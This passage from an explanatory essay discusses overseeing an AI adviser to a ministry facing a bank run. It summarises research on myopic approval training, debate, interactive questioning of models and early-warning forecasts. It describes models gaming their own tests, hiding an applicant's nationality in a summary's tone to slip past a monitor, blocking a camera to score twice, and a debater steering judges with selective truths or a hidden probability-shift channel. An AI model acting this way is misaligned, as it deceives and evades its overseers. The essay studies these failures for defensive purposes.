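If the ministry's oracle suggested asking the five largest depositors tonight whether they plan to stay, an official could rate how useful that would be, and developers could reward the oracle immediately. This is process supervision with the added rule that a step's results must never affect the reward for that step.

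In the first of three experiments comparing MONA with ordinary training, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a program, then write the program, and rewarded it for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. Its rewards rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

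In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little money left after expenses. The monitor did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the decisions.

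In the third experiment, a program had to push one box into a hole in a simple grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Programs that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice, but the MONA program didn't. When the researchers made the approvals less accurate, the MONA program needed to plan a few steps ahead to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of planning lengths.

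The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's score as the approval. The model in training learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary. A ministry that scored each piece of advice by its results would bring back the same incentive.

The method's drawback is that the system learns only what its overseer can recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval. The result of the game eventually showed that the move was good, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward itself may be faulty, a strategy nobody understands could be brilliant or terrible, and people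 can't always tell which.

If the ministry's oracle recommended a step for reasons it couldn't explain, officials who saw no point in the step would give it no credit, and training would discourage such advice even when it was right. Officials could still approve good ideas they would never have had themselves, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. They could also use a prediction market to judge plans. But in the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, which would reward the cheating.

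The blog post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* expects process-based supervision of powerful systems to take a great deal of work. To judge a late step in a long project, an auditor may need to know almost everything that came before, so a fair audit could take as much work as redoing the project. The post also predicts that the system's explanations will gradually become more elaborate and turn into manipulation, or even into false statements where the auditor can't check them. It considers this much less dangerous than a system learning to seize power, which the method gives the system less reason to do.

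Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA can't stop a system from deceiving its overseer in a single step. This makes it less useful to the ministry, because the recommendation to guarantee the deposits is a single step. Approval in advance could keep an adviser from pursuing a hidden plan over months of small recommendations, but the official would have to judge the deposit guarantee by forecasting its effects.

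### True statements that steer the judge

An adviser can also influence a decision without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, from September 2026, describes a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is using only true evidence, chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance was the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also come to believe that maintenance was neglected, which nobody debated.

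In the ministry's debate, Alice might show that a run is likely by talking only about foreign depositors. The minister would be right to expect a run, but might design a guarantee that leaves out equally nervous domestic companies. Bob can't refute Alice, because everything she said was true.

The paper proves a narrower result about doubly-efficient debate. Alice and Bob both estimate each step's probability by sampling, so the rules must tolerate small errors in Alice's stated probabilities. Alice can use that tolerance to send a hidden message by shifting every probability slightly up for "yes" or down for "no". If she shifts the probability by Δ at each of *T* steps, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until she has conveyed the whole message, and her chance of winning hardly changes.

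This channel is very slow. With the protocol's constants and the lowest sensitivity the theorem covers (*K* = 1), Alice can safely move each probability by only about 0.04 percentage points. Even if every step were close to an even chance, a reader would need about 1.4 million steps to recover one "yes" or "no" with 84% accuracy. Choosing which true facts to mention is presumably a much quicker way to influence a minister, but the paper only illustrates this possibility and includes no tests on human judges.

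Its partial remedy is to let Bob object when Alice's probabilities keep leaning the same way, even if each one is accurate enough on its own. With this rule, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, while an Alice who leans by more than a set amount wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the objection. In an ordinary debate, the rules could similarly let Bob point out that all of Alice's examples concern foreigners.

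Buhl and colleagues mention the same weakness in their safety case, noting that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss true but misleading ones. The ministry could reduce the risk by holding a separate debate on any other belief it plans to act on, such as which depositors are likely to leave.

### Questioning the oracle directly

A minister may have only one oracle and no opponent to argue with it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also from September 2026, sets out when a person can safely accept a model's claim after questioning it:

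- The claim and the records behind it stay fixed during the questioning.
- Each check that counts as evidence has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.
- The person has a known chance of carrying out each check correctly.
- The person decides in advance how much evidence is enough, and rejects the claim if any check fails.

The paper's example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and the organiser picks one at random for each check. If only one requirement is broken, each check has a 1% chance of finding it. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, she needs about 300 random checks, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. Random checks save work when a false claim would mean many broken requirements. If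 half would be broken, five checks are enough.

Long reviews also make the organiser more likely to reject a good schedule by mistake. If she gets each check right 99.9% of the time, she has about a 74% chance of completing 300 checks without an error.

The ministry could use this method on the oracle's claims about the bank's accounts. But the guarantees don't cover contested judgements or questions whose evidence is unavailable, so they don't cover a claim about what savers will do on Monday.

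The researchers also ran simulations in which one model questioned another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet had not changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to check them. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same exam, but the questioner still accepted 37% of the wrong first answers.

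These models weren't following the full method, so the results don't test its guarantees, and nobody has tried the method with people. The results do suggest that when the questioner can't check the replies, surviving questioning is weak evidence that an answer is right. A minister asking about the next twenty years of banking is in much the same position as Haiku on the harder exam.

### Early signs

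The ministry can also make the decision in stages, starting with a step it can reverse and watching for signs that it chose badly. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find useful signs. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of a distant event, then asks which earlier events would change that forecast most, and by how much. The answers form a tree of events leading to the distant one.

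A sign is useful if it has a reasonable chance of appearing and would change the forecast if it did. A sign that would greatly change the forecast but will almost certainly never appear isn't worth watching for. McCaslin and colleagues combine these considerations in a measure called value of information, which is how much someone expects to learn about the distant event from finding out whether the sign appeared.

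Researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly specialists in AI and its risks, about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight skilled forecasters rated a selection of these against the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question from the whole set would still remove only about 6% of a forecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

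There were only eight raters, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. The ratings also depend on how people said they would change their minds. Starting in 2030, researchers can check whether people actually change their minds that way.

Officials could use such a sign with the two advisers who disagree about whether a guarantee will make banks reckless. Suppose the first, who expects it to, gives an 80% chance that risky lending will grow by more than a fifth within two years, and the second gives 30%. If officials began by thinking each adviser equally likely to be right, and lending does grow that much, the probability that the first is right becomes

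(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%.

If lending doesn't grow that much, it falls to 22%.

If the first adviser puts the chance of another rescue within twenty years at 60% and the second puts it at 20%, the ministry's own forecast starts at 40%. After two years, it would rise to 49% or fall to 29%. This update would be useful to a ministry that planned to withdraw the guarantee if the risk went above 45%. If the ministry planned to keep the guarantee in either case, it would learn something about its advisers but make the same decision.

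Both advisers could be wrong, and the calculation can't show that. Banks might disguise their risky lending once they know officials are watching it, which would make the sign less likely to appear even if the first adviser were right. The ministry can act on the sign only if it has kept the power to change course. It could write a review date into the guarantee, though savers might then withdraw their money shortly before it.

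### How much a week is worth

Tonight the ministry can at least work out how accurate an answer it needs. Suppose a run would cost the country €10 billion, and a guarantee would prevent it but cost €2 billion in the long run. The guarantee is worthwhile if the chance of a run is above 20%. If the oracle's estimate is 40% and a debate narrows the range only to 30–60%, the minister can offer the guarantee without settling the exact figure. If the debate narrows the range only to 10–30%, she needs a better answer or more time.

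Suppose her best estimate of the chance of a run is 30%. The guarantee costs €2 billion, and doing nothing costs €3 billion on average. But an audit due on Friday will show for certain whether a run is coming. If she could wait safely until then, she would need the guarantee only 30% of the time, at an average cost of €0.6 billion. Being able to wait safely would therefore be worth up to €1.4 billion.

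Waiting is rarely safe. Let *w* be the chance that a run, if one is coming, starts before Friday, when it would be too late for a guarantee. The average cost of waiting, in billions of euros, is

0.3 × [10*w* + 2(1 − *w*)] = 0.6 + 2.4*w*.

This is less than 2 only if *w* is below about 58%. The minister can't check *w* either, but she doesn't need to know it precisely. If rumours are already spreading, she may be confident that it is above 58%, and then she should act tonight. If the bank has enough cash to last the week, she may be confident that it is lower.

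She might also be able to gain the week, for example with an emergency loan that keeps the bank open until Friday. By these figures, any reliable way to do this that cost less than €1.4 billion would be better than offering the full guarantee tonight. The head of the Irish inquiry also thought that even a week would have been worth having.

An audit can't show how the guarantee will affect banking by 2046, and her €2 billion estimate of its long-run cost already includes a guess about that. If the cost were €5 billion, she should offer the guarantee only if the chance of a run was above 50%. So tonight's decision depends partly on a forecast that nobody can check for twenty years. But she can work out how wrong the forecast would have to be to change her decision. If the chance of a run is 40% and she has no time to wait, the guarantee is worth offering unless its long-run cost would be more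 than €4 billion, twice her estimate.
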